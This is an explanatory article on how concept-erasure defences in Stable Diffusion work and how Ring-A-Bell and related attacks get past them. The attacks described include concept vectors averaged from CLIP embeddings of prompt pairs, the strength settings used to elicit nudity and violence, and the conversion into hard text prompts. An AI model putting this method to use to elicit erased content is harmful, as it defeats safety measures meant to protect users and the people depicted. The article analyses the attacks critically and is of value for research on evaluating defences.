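# Concept-vector attacks on text-to-image models: Ring-A-Bell and related methods

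## Which parts of an image generator matter here, and what does erasing a concept change?

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is the best-known one whose weights anybody can download. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) report in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than 2.3 billion English image–caption pairs from the web and did not try to leave out pairs already marked as inappropriate. A model trained on such material can produce things some people object to, such as a living painter's style, a trademarked character, nudity or violence. Concept erasure methods try to stop a generator from producing one such thing while preserving its other abilities.

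The most direct way to stop a model from producing unwanted images is to filter the training data and retrain from scratch, as the makers of Stable Diffusion did for version 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from the older version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from the retrained one. These limits have led to interest in methods that use less compute, by editing a finished model or steering it while it runs. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent their own edit, even with access to the model's weights.

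*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) tests claims like that one. It computes a vector for the erased concept from a public text encoder, then searches for a prompt that carries it without using the erased model. Whether this can work depends on which part of the generator an erasure method edits.

### From a prompt to a picture

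Stable Diffusion 1.x consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. A tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "a photo of a red car", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then pads the sequence to 77 positions, the most the encoder can handle.

The text encoder then turns the tokens into a text embedding. The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and captions so that a caption and its picture get similar vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses only the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, although the name "ViT-L/14" describes the image half. The text embedding is a table with one row of 768 numbers per token position. Each row also depends on the tokens before it, so "car" after "red" gets a different row from "car" after "toy".

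The developers used this encoder ready-made and kept it frozen while they trained the rest of the model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) had instead trained their own text encoder jointly with the denoiser in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion. Because Stable Diffusion 1.x uses stock CLIP, anyone can download the exact network that encodes its prompts.

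The denoiser, a type of network called a U-Net, generates a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Working on the latent instead of the full image saves a great deal of computation. The latent starts as random noise. At each of about 50 steps, the denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampling program removes part of it. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into pixels.

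Training teaches the denoiser that one skill, noise prediction. The developers take a compressed training picture $z_0$, mix in noise, and penalise the network for wrong guesses about what they added:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, $t$ is the step number, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so latents at large $t$ are nearly all noise. The noisy latent is $z_t$, the caption's text embedding is $c$, the denoiser with weights $\theta$ is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

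The text embedding enters the denoiser through layers called cross-attention, and nowhere else. Rombach and colleagues define them like this:

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c,\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each location in the half-finished picture, which the denoiser represents internally as $\varphi(z_t)$, supplies a query $Q$, and each token supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. The softmax turns the match between queries and keys into weights that add up to one, and each location receives the average of the values, weighted accordingly. Dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The three $W$ matrices belong to the denoiser. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the role of these layers with two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt that included the word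 "car" and one from a prompt that did not. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word. Self-attention, in which locations of the picture attend to each other, contributed to the car's features in both pictures.

One more device matters, because several defences are variations on it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed dropping the caption at random during training and putting an empty marker in its place, so that one network can predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the program runs it both ways and exaggerates the difference:

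$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The term $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$ is the prediction for the empty prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$, where $s=1+w$.) At $s=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values give pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less. The bracketed term is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction at that step, and erasing a concept mostly means weakening or reversing this change for prompts that ask for the concept.

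### Defences that retrain the denoiser

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the method of Gandikota and colleagues. They want a new model that gives an image less probability the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta_E}}$$

The weights $\theta^*$ are those of the original model, which stays frozen, and $\theta$ are the weights under training. The number $\eta_E$ sets how hard the edit pushes. (Gandikota and colleagues call it plain $\eta$, a letter that Ring-A-Bell uses for something else.) Bayes' rule and the link between noise predictions and gradients of log-probability turn this wish into a training target:

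$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta_E\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\big]$$

The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Training needs only the concept's name, not pictures. For a concept such as "Van Gogh", the program generates a partly denoised latent with the model being trained, then runs the frozen model on it with and without the name. It combines the two predictions as above and adjusts the new weights to bring the trained model's prediction closer to the result. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as the squared distance between the two sides. Gandikota and colleagues run 1,000 of these updates, one example at a time.

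If the edit leaves the prediction for the empty prompt unchanged, substituting this target into the guidance formula shows that, with $\eta_E=1$, the erased model pushes the picture away from Van Gogh as hard as the original model pushed towards him, whatever the guidance scale. But the training enforces this only for the text that the trainers supplied. How the edited denoiser treats other embeddings depends on how far the change spreads through shared weights.

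The effect of erasing a concept also depends on which weights the method retrains. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, and it removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him while leaving other painters nearly untouched. ESD-u retrains everything except cross-attention, and it removes the style more widely, including bits of it in other artists' work. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for concepts like nudity that can appear without being mentioned in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues describe their settings in one compressed sentence, which most naturally means ESD-u at strength 1 for nudity and ESD-x at strength 3 for violence. If so, they used ESD-x for violence even though prompts often leave it unnamed, which is the kind of case where Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u.

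Success rates against "ESD" from different papers may not be for the same model, because papers describe and train ESD differently. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as retraining all parameters, which differs from the original definition. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x as a baseline, but with 200 updates per concept at ten times the original learning rate.

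Concept Ablation takes a different approach to what the model should draw instead. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ask the user for an anchor, a broader concept to overwrite the target: "painting" for "Van Gogh painting", "cat" for "Grumpy Cat". Their preferred loss pulls the prediction for the target prompt $c^*$ towards the prediction for the anchor prompt $c_a$:

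$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_a,t)\big)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*,t)\rVert\right]$$

The weight $w_t$ varies with the step, and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training holds the anchor's prediction fixed. An alternative version, which worked less well, runs ordinary training on pictures of the anchor paired with the target's prompt. Both versions use about 1,000 anchor images generated from 200 prompts, add a term that keeps the anchor itself intact, and take roughly five minutes per concept.

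Kumari and colleagues tried the method on three sets of weights: the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the whole U-Net, and the embedding of the concept's words inside the text encoder. The last, the only one in the encoder, was the most fragile. After they ablated Van Gogh this way, a prompt for "Van Gough" could bring the style back, whereas with the cross-attention version it did not. So by 2023 there was already evidence that an erasure can work for the exact words it was trained on but fail for similar ones.

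*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds the target concept's tokens in a prompt, computes the attention weights from each part of the picture to those tokens, and trains the U-Net to reduce the sum of the squared weights. Because the prompt affects the picture only through cross-attention, a token that attracts no attention has little influence on the picture. The method needs a few reference images, about 35 updates and about 30 seconds. If a concept has no clear name, the method first learns a new token embedding for it from example pictures, a technique called textual inversion. This adds an entry to the encoder's input table but does not retrain the encoder.

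ESD, Forget-Me-Not and the U-Net versions of Concept Ablation leave the text encoder unchanged, which is important for Ring-A-Bell. A given prompt produces exactly the same embedding in the erased model as in the original, and the two models differ only in how the denoiser responds to it.

Defenders can edit the encoder instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method by Poppi and colleagues that retrains CLIP on matched sets of safe and unsafe texts and images. The survey notes that this method needs a large, carefully curated dataset, while other methods need almost no data. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier* covers AdvUnlearn, whose developers tried erasing at various layers of both networks and found that edits to the text encoder resisted adversarial prompts best. Hsu and colleagues tested neither method.

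### Defences that steer or filter

A negative prompt is text that describes what the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so each step moves away from the unwanted description and towards the wanted one. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) writes this as $\hat\epsilon^{+}+\phi\,(\hat\epsilon^{+}-\hat\epsilon^{-})$, where $\hat\epsilon^{+}$ and $\hat\epsilon^{-}$ are the predictions for the wanted and unwanted prompts and $\phi$ is the guidance scale minus one. Negative prompting changes no weights, and the same text encoder reads both prompts.

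Safe Latent Diffusion, or SLD, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, for a text $c_S$ that lists unwanted content:

$$\bar\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\gamma\big],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The user's prompt is $c_p$. The factor $\mu$ holds a separate number for every element of the latent. It is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unwanted text by a set threshold, so a harmless prompt should pass with little alteration. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a cap. (Schramowski and colleagues describe a cap of 1, although their printed formula takes the maximum of 1 and the scaled gap, where a cap would need the minimum.)

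SLD has a warm-up period that leaves the first few steps unchanged to preserve the overall composition, and a momentum term that strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues define four configurations of these settings. "Weak" waits 15 steps and uses a safety scale of 200, "medium" waits 10 and uses 1,000, and "strong" and "max" are more aggressive still. Hsu and colleagues test the last three. SLD retrains neither the denoiser nor the text encoder. It uses the encoder's representation of the unwanted text to set the direction of the correction, so the correction may be weaker when an image develops the same content in a way that this representation doesn't capture.

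Filters don't change the generator. The safety checker released with the first Stable Diffusion is a classifier that checks each generated image and withholds it if it seems unsafe. Some services also screen the prompt before generating an image. Hsu and colleagues note that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 checked both prompts and images and was trained on data with adult content removed.

Zhang and colleagues chose not to rely on a word list, a crude kind of prompt filter, because deleting a token from the vocabulary harms every other prompt that uses it. For example, removing "Hillary Clinton" can spoil "Bill Clinton". Textual inversion can also recover the deleted concept, since the denoiser can still draw it.

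### What an attacker may have

Steering and filtering happen in the code around the model, so anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine can drop the negative prompt or switch off the checker. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that appeared to freely generate images that the checker would have withheld. These defences make sense mainly where a company runs the model and customers see only the results. Erasure in the weights is meant to survive a public release, so it has to face attackers who have more access to the model.

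An attacker with the erased model's weights has white-box access. P4D, an attack that Chin and colleagues published in 2023, uses it to look for a prompt that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original model does for the forbidden concept. Hsu and colleagues derive a more general version, which adds up the mismatch over all steps:

$$L_{\text{white}}=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\rho\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\big)\rVert^2\right]$$

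Here $c$ is the concept, $\tilde c$ is the disguised version the attacker is looking for, and $\rho$ is a weighting factor. Ring-A-Bell does not build on this calculation, because it needs the erased model and the original, many samples for a stable estimate, and two architectures similar enough for their noise predictions to be comparable. These requirements mean it can't be used against a commercial service.

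Customers of such a service can only submit prompts, look at the pictures and try again. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, point out that several services also accept more than one prompt per image and add or subtract the corresponding predictions. They used this to make models generate erased objects, such as zebras, without optimisation or access to the weights.

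During its search, Ring-A-Bell needs an open text encoder but not the target model's weights or outputs. Hsu and colleagues use CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder, call the method model-agnostic and describe the access as black-box. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the same requirement as white-box access to the encoder and count it as a limit on the method's practical use. "Text-encoder-only" is a more exact name. How much the requirement limits an attacker depends on the target. It is easy to meet for a model built on Stable Diffusion 1.x, because the encoder is a free download and the defences above mostly leave it unedited. If a service keeps its encoder secret, an attacker who uses CLIP is guessing that it matches. Stable Diffusion's open successor *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder, so a vector from one of the two covers only part of the denoiser's text input.

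Hsu and colleagues score an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts whose images a detector classifies as containing the concept.

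## How is a concept vector extracted from a text encoder?

A concept vector is a set of numbers that, when added to a prompt's text embedding, should make the generator draw the concept along with whatever else the prompt describes. Hsu and colleagues obtain one by subtraction. They encode a prompt that mentions the concept and a nearly identical prompt that doesn't, subtract the second embedding from the first, and average the result over many such pairs:

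$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{c})-f(P_i^{\neg c})\right]$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{c}$ is the $i$-th prompt with the concept, $P_i^{\neg c}$ is the matching prompt without it, and $N$ is the number of prompt pairs.

Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write the prompt pairs. For a painter's style, it listed landscapes and natural scenery, and one prompt in each pair ended "with Van Gogh style" while the other left those words out. For broader concepts, they told ChatGPT to change only the few words in each sentence that carried the concept. Their main experiments used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence.

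### What matching and averaging remove

A toy case with three invented numbers per embedding shows how this works:

| Scene | With a car | Without a car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| street | (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| farm | (0.2, 1.0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.0, 0.8) | (0, 1.0, −0.2) |
| mean | (0.55, 0.95, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.05, 0.55) | (0, 0.9, −0.05) |

The first number depends only on the scene, so it cancels when we subtract. The second rises by a similar amount in both scenes, so it makes up nearly all of the concept vector. The third goes up a little on the street and down a little on the farm. This is a side effect of putting a car in a particular place, and averaging nearly removes it.

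Subtraction also removes the sentence template, such as "a photo of", which matters because templates dominate CLIP embeddings, as the later MMP-Attack paper found.

The mean of the differences, shown in the bottom row, equals the difference of the means, so it doesn't matter how the prompts with a car are paired with those without. If we cross the pairs and subtract "farm" from "street with a car" and "street" from "farm with a car", we get (0.7, 0.9, −0.4) and (−0.7, 0.9, 0.3), and their mean is still (0, 0.9, −0.05). Matching the prompts ensures that the same scenes appear equally often on both sides. If all the car prompts were about streets and all the others about farms, the vector would be (0.7, 0.9, −0.4), and adding it to a prompt would bring in the street as well as the car.

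Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. If every car in the prompts is parked on wet asphalt, the vector includes wet asphalt, however many pairs there are. Nobody can list all plausible scenarios, so in practice the vector that Hsu and colleagues extract is independent only of the contexts ChatGPT supplied, although they say it covers them all and so avoids "context-dependent influence."

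Some users of the method skip the subtraction. *ASR Ring-A-Bell*, part of the documentation for eval-learn, a software package that runs Ring-A-Bell against erased models, explains how to make a vector for a new concept by averaging the embeddings of prompts that contain it. In the toy case this gives (0.55, 0.95, 0.5), which has as much "car" as before but also some street and farm.

A photo-search experiment in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) suggests that omitting the subtraction hurts results. Trager, Perera and colleagues tried to find photos from descriptions that mention a particular garment, given only five example pictures of it. They encoded each description with a generic word such as "shirt", added the average CLIP embedding of the five pictures, and subtracted the average for shirts in general. This scored 37.0, on a scale where 100 means that the right photo always came first,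 compared with 22.1 without the subtraction. However, they averaged image embeddings, whereas Ring-A-Bell averages text embeddings.

### One row for every token position

CLIP's text encoder can produce a single vector that summarises the whole text, as well as the table with one row per token position. In their formula, Hsu and colleagues use $f$ for "text encoder" without specifying which output they mean. The table is the natural choice because the denoiser takes it as input.

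Copies of the vector in other projects also suggest that it has 77 rows of 768 numbers. The copy that eval-learn uses has that shape. RECE, a separate project, hosts a 238 kB copy on Hugging Face, *nudity_embedding_ring_a_bell.pt*. At four bytes per number, a 77 × 768 table needs about 236.5 kB, while a single summary vector of 768 numbers needs about 3 kB. This evidence is indirect, since neither copy comes from Hsu and colleagues, but it would be odd for both to have the same wrong shape.

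So the concept vector is a table of 59,136 numbers, with one row for each of 77 token positions. The embeddings of "a wheat field" and "a wheat field with Van Gogh style" have identical rows for "a wheat field", because later tokens don't affect earlier rows, so the difference there is exactly zero. The embeddings differ in every later row, starting where one prompt continues with "with" and the other has ended. This includes the padding rows, which come after the painter's name and depend on it. For short prompts, most of the concept vector's nonzero rows are padding rows.

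Word position can also add noise. If one prompt of a pair has "car" where the other has a word that the tokenizer splits in two, every later word sits one row lower in the second prompt, and the subtraction compares the rows of different words. ChatGPT is instructed to keep most of the sentence, which limits this problem but does not eliminate it. Prompts of different lengths cause a milder version, because the phrase "with Van Gogh style" starts in a different row each time and its average is spread over several rows.

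### Voting on signs, and subtracting opposites

QF-Attack subtracted matched CLIP embeddings before Ring-A-Bell did. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) introduced the attack, which adds five characters to the end of a prompt so that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates something different. Finding the characters requires only the CLIP text encoder. The targeted version tries to remove one thing from the picture and leave the rest alone, for instance the young man from "a snake and a young man".

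For this, ChatGPT writes ten simple scenes that end in "and a young man". Zhuang and colleagues delete that phrase from each scene, encode both versions and subtract, which gives ten difference vectors $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$. Up to this point the procedure is the same as Ring-A-Bell's. But instead of averaging the vectors, they hold a vote on the sign of each number:

$$I_j=1\ \text{ if }\ \Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sign}(d_{i,j})\Big|>\varepsilon n,\qquad I_j=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

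Here $d_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th number of the $i$-th difference, $n$ is the number of scenes, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. With $n=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$, the sum has to exceed 9, so a position passes only if all ten differences have the same sign there. A position whose number went up or down at random would pass about once in 512 times. Zhuang and colleagues call the positions that pass "steerable key dimensions".

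Zhuang and colleagues then search for five characters that make the altered prompt's embedding as different as possible from the original's, comparing only those positions. They measure similarity with cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors but not their lengths.

In the toy case, with two scenes and the same threshold, the signs are (0, +, +) and (0, +, −), so the vote gives (0, 1, 0), whereas the averaged vector was (0, 0.9, −0.05). The vote drops the unreliable third number, which seems useful, but it also ignores size. With ten scenes, a position that rises by 0.001 in every scene counts fully, while one that rises by 5 in nine scenes and falls by 0.01 in the tenth does not count. Unlike in Ring-A-Bell, the pairing also matters here, because a large difference between two scenes can flip the sign of a small change from the concept.

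More important for the comparison, the vote shows where a concept appears in the embedding but not its direction or strength. That is enough to remove a concept, which requires pushing the embedding away from where it was, but not to add one, such as adding "car" to a prompt about a beach.

To test whether the attack removed its target from the images, Zhuang and colleagues used CLIP itself to score how closely the images matched a description of the target. The average score fell from 0.229 without an attack to 0.186 with their best search method, and to 0.223 with five random characters. Each average covers 20 prompts with ten images each. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so the best method's average drop is only about as large as the ordinary variation between images.

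Hsu and colleagues use QF-Attack as the baseline for Ring-A-Bell. Because QF-Attack removes content, they set it to remove the opposite of the concept they want, for example words about peace when they want violence. Zhuang and colleagues did not design QF-Attack for this use, which matters when interpreting Ring-A-Bell's better results.

A later attack keeps the average but changes the pairs. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, or JPA, had ChatGPT supply words for a concept together with their antonyms, and averaged the differences between the embeddings of the single words:

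$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal T(r_i^{+})-\mathcal T(r_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the text encoder, and $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are a word and its opposite. For a harmless concept such as wetness, the pairs might be "wet" and "dry", or "soaked" and "parched". Ma and colleagues list eight pairs for each concept.

The formula is the same as Ring-A-Bell's, but it averages over synonyms instead of scenes. This should remove what is peculiar to one word, such as the hint of heat in "parched", but the average contains no information on how the concept behaves inside a longer description. The choice of opposites also matters. Subtracting "dry" from "wet" gives a vector that points away from dryness as well as toward wetness, and if the two words lie on opposite sides of a neutral point, it will be longer than a vector that compares "wet" with its absence. The same strength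 can therefore have different effects in the two methods.

Antonyms also suit some concepts better than others, since a car or Van Gogh has no opposite. Where opposites exist, they may differ in more than the concept. For example, one of the pairs that Ma and colleagues use for violence contrasts a loud sound with a quiet one. With only eight pairs, each contributes an eighth of the result.

### How many pairs does it take?

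Hsu and colleagues tried three numbers of pairs for each concept and measured the attack success rate of the resulting prompts. These are the rates without the safety checker for four of the defences they tested:

| Concept | Pairs | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 10 | 25.26% | 24.21% | 84.21% | 32.63% |
| Nudity | 30 | 24.21% | 37.89% | 90.53% | 28.42% |
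| Nudity | 50 | 35.79% | 42.11% | 91.58% | 34.74% |
| Violence | 10 | 57.20% | 14.40% | 80.00% | 80.80% |
| Violence | 20 | 66.00% | 18.80% | 87.60% | 89.20% |
| Violence | 30 | 54.00% | 19.20% | 76.40% | 80.00% |

Ring-A-Bell concludes that using more prompt pairs makes the vector less dependent on context and so strengthens the attack. For nudity, the attack worked best with 50 pairs against all seven defences and on the unerased model. However, going from 10 to 30 pairs helped only against the three SLD settings.

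The differences are also small in absolute terms. Hsu and colleagues used 95 nudity prompts and generated one image for each, so the rise on ESD from 25.26% to 35.79% is from 24 images to 34. Chance alone would typically move each count by four or five. The agreement among the eight models isn't independent confirmation, because all eight received the same prompts and one lucky search would raise every column. I think this is weak evidence that 50 pairs beat 10, and it can't show where the gains stop.

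For violence, the rate peaks at 20 pairs on every model except SLD-Max. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the pairs. The first 20 are all about blood, and the last ten add firearms and robbery. Q16, the classifier that decides whether an image counts as violent, detects blood easily, so a vector built only from bloody scenes scores higher.

This explanation is plausible, but it means that the number of pairs and the kind of scene changed together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of either. It also means that the vector with the best score is not necessarily the best vector for violence. The vector from 30 pairs may capture more of what people mean by "violence" but score lower because the classifier recognizes a narrower range of it. Or it may be worse because an average of blood and robbery matches neither well. Q16 classifications alone can't distinguish these two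 possibilities. That would require looking at the images or running 30 pairs that are all about blood.

### Are concepts straight directions in CLIP's text space?

Adding one fixed vector to any prompt makes sense only if a concept changes the embedding in roughly the same way wherever it occurs. Older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, are known to roughly have this property. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In CLIP, a word's vector depends on its context, so it isn't obvious that the same arithmetic should work.

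Trager and colleagues gave the question an exact form. They take a grid of texts, for example every combination of a few colours with a few objects, and call the embeddings decomposable if each one is a sum of one vector per part:

$$u_{(\text{red},\,\text{car})}=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{car}}$$

They prove that this holds exactly when the difference between two embeddings does not depend on what the two texts have in common. The toy embeddings are only approximately decomposable, because adding a car changes "street" by (0, 0.8, 0.1) and "farm" by (0, 1.0, −0.2). Exact decomposability is a strong condition. The twenty embeddings for every combination of five colours and four objects would have to fit into a space of at most eight dimensions, whereas twenty arbitrary vectors in CLIP's space would normally span twenty.

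Trager and colleagues prove that, even when the condition fails, averaging gives the decomposable set closest to the real embeddings. The vector for a part is the mean of all embeddings that contain the part, minus the mean of the whole grid. They call these vectors "ideal words" because they usually don't match the embedding of any actual word.

Ring-A-Bell's concept vector follows from this result. Suppose a grid of prompts has scenes along one side and "with a car" and "without a car" along the other. The ideal word for "with a car" minus the ideal word for "without a car" equals the mean embedding of the prompts with a car minus the mean embedding of those without, because the mean of the whole grid cancels. This difference is $\hat c$, so Ring-A-Bell's average is the best single vector for the concept, in the least-squares sense, over the scenes in the pairs. In the toy case, each scene's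 actual change differs from $\hat c$ by about a fifth of the length of $\hat c$.

The theory also gives a condition for when the fit is exact. CLIP is trained so that the larger the dot product of a text vector and an image vector, the more probable the pair. Adding text vectors therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and probabilities multiply when the things they describe are independent. Trager and colleagues show that, provided the image embeddings span the whole space, a grid of texts is decomposable if and only if its parts are independent given any image. For cars, this would mean that once you have the picture, knowing that the caption mentions a street gives you no further information about whether it mentions a car.

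That is too strict to hold exactly for real captions, so they also prove a weaker result. Suppose that, for a given photo, CLIP scores "with a car" higher than "without a car" whichever scene the caption names, and the same scene scores highest with or without the car. Then replacing the real embeddings with the sums of ideal words doesn't change which caption CLIP scores highest for that photo.

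Their experiments with CLIP ViT-L/14 mostly support the approximation:

- When they projected the embeddings of "a photo of a" followed by red, blue or pink and by car or house into three dimensions, the points formed a shape with roughly parallel edges. They also saw this pattern for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no repeated phrases, so it does not come only from repeating the same words.
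- They classified photos from a dataset whose labels pair an adjective with an object. Comparing each photo with all 28,175 combined captions got 7.7% of the pairs right. Using 360 ideal words got 11.5%, and captions with only the object or only the adjective got 10.0%. On a dataset of shoes, the combined captions were better than the ideal words, at 12.4% against 10.8%, and the separate captions got 8.4%.
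- They used averaging to remove an unwanted context from a classifier. For hair colour in portraits, averaging over gender cut the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group from 14.9 to 1.6 percentage points. For water birds and land birds, averaging over backgrounds cut it only from 39.1 to 23.3.

For concept vectors, the most important result is that averaging over backgrounds removes only part of CLIP's association between water birds and water. In the classification tests on both datasets, vectors averaged over many combinations did better than captions that name one part alone. This favours averaging over scenes, as Ring-A-Bell's pairs do, rather than using JPA's pairs, but the gain was only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points and the task was different.

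These tests use CLIP's single summary vector, while Stable Diffusion uses the full table of token rows. For image generation, Trager and colleagues computed ideal words from all the token rows joined into one long vector. In the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changes what "green" means. When they replaced the prompt's embedding with a sum of ideal words, computed over five colours and four objects, the generator produced a house that was green in colour. Swapping in other colours, or a bike for the house, also worked. They present these images as a qualitative check and give no success rates. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different CLIP encoder from version 1.x.

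*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) also manipulates concepts in Stable Diffusion by algebra, but it treats a concept as a subspace, which can have several dimensions, rather than a single direction. As Trager and colleagues point out, this algebra works on the denoiser's predictions rather than on text embeddings, so it doesn't show that the encoder's output has the same structure. The idea of a subspace still fits the violence experiment, because if blood and robbery change the embedding in different ways, a single vector can only average the two changes, and the result depends on how many pairs of each kind are included.

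The more recent *Inference-Time CLIP Embedding Manipulation for Compositional Text-to-Image Alignment* (Hong, Choi and colleagues) describes how image generators often omit an object from the prompt or give an attribute to the wrong object. It cites studies that attribute these failures to the limited capacity of CLIP's text encoder for fine detail. If the encoder confuses the parts of a prompt such as "a red car and a blue bench", a vector built from its output will carry some of that confusion, and using more pairs will not remove it when the same confusion occurs in all of them.

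## How is a concept vector turned into a prompt?

Users prompt an image generator with words, so a concept vector, which is a table of numbers, has to be converted into text. Ring-A-Bell does this in two steps. It adds the vector to the embedding of an ordinary prompt, then searches for real tokens whose embedding is close to the sum.

### Adding the vector to a prompt

Hsu and colleagues write the first step as

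$$\tilde P_{\text{cont}}=f(P)+\eta\,\hat c$$

Here $P$ is the starting prompt, $f$ is the text encoder, $\hat c$ is the concept vector and $\eta$ is the strength, which the attacker chooses. The result is a soft prompt, an embedding that need not match any text, whereas a hard prompt is a sequence of real tokens.

In the toy case, suppose the prompt "beach" has the embedding (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Adding the car vector (0, 0.9, −0.05) at strength 2 gives (0.5, 1.9, 0.3). The first number, which depends on the scene, stays the same. The second, which represents cars, is now about twice as high as for "street" with a car (0.9) or "farm" with a car (1.0). So a strength above 1 can produce an embedding that represents the concept more strongly than an ordinary prompt that mentions it.

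Hsu and colleagues used a strength of 3 for nudity and 5.5 for violence in their main experiments. In their harmless demonstrations they used 3.5 for cars and 0.9 for Van Gogh's style. A higher strength for one concept doesn't necessarily mean a larger shift in the embedding, because the shift also depends on the length of the concept's vector. Raising the strength helps the attack only up to a point.

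Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own machine could pass the soft prompt straight to the denoiser, which receives prompts as embeddings. Companies that sell access to a generator normally accept text, so an attacker needs a hard prompt to target them. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that hard prompts have another advantage because they can be found with one model and used on another. Soft prompts can't be transferred this way because models differ in the size and meaning of their embeddings.

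### Finding the nearest text

The second step is a search for the hard prompt $\hat P$ whose embedding lies nearest to the soft prompt:

$$\min_{\hat P}\ \lVert f(\hat P)-\tilde P_{\text{cont}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat P\in S^K$$

$S$ is the encoder's vocabulary and $K$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. In the toy case, a text with the embedding (0.6, 1.5, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.18 from the target. A text with the embedding (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) has a squared distance of 2.90, nearly all of it from the missing car. The first text is closer overall, although it matches the beach less exactly.

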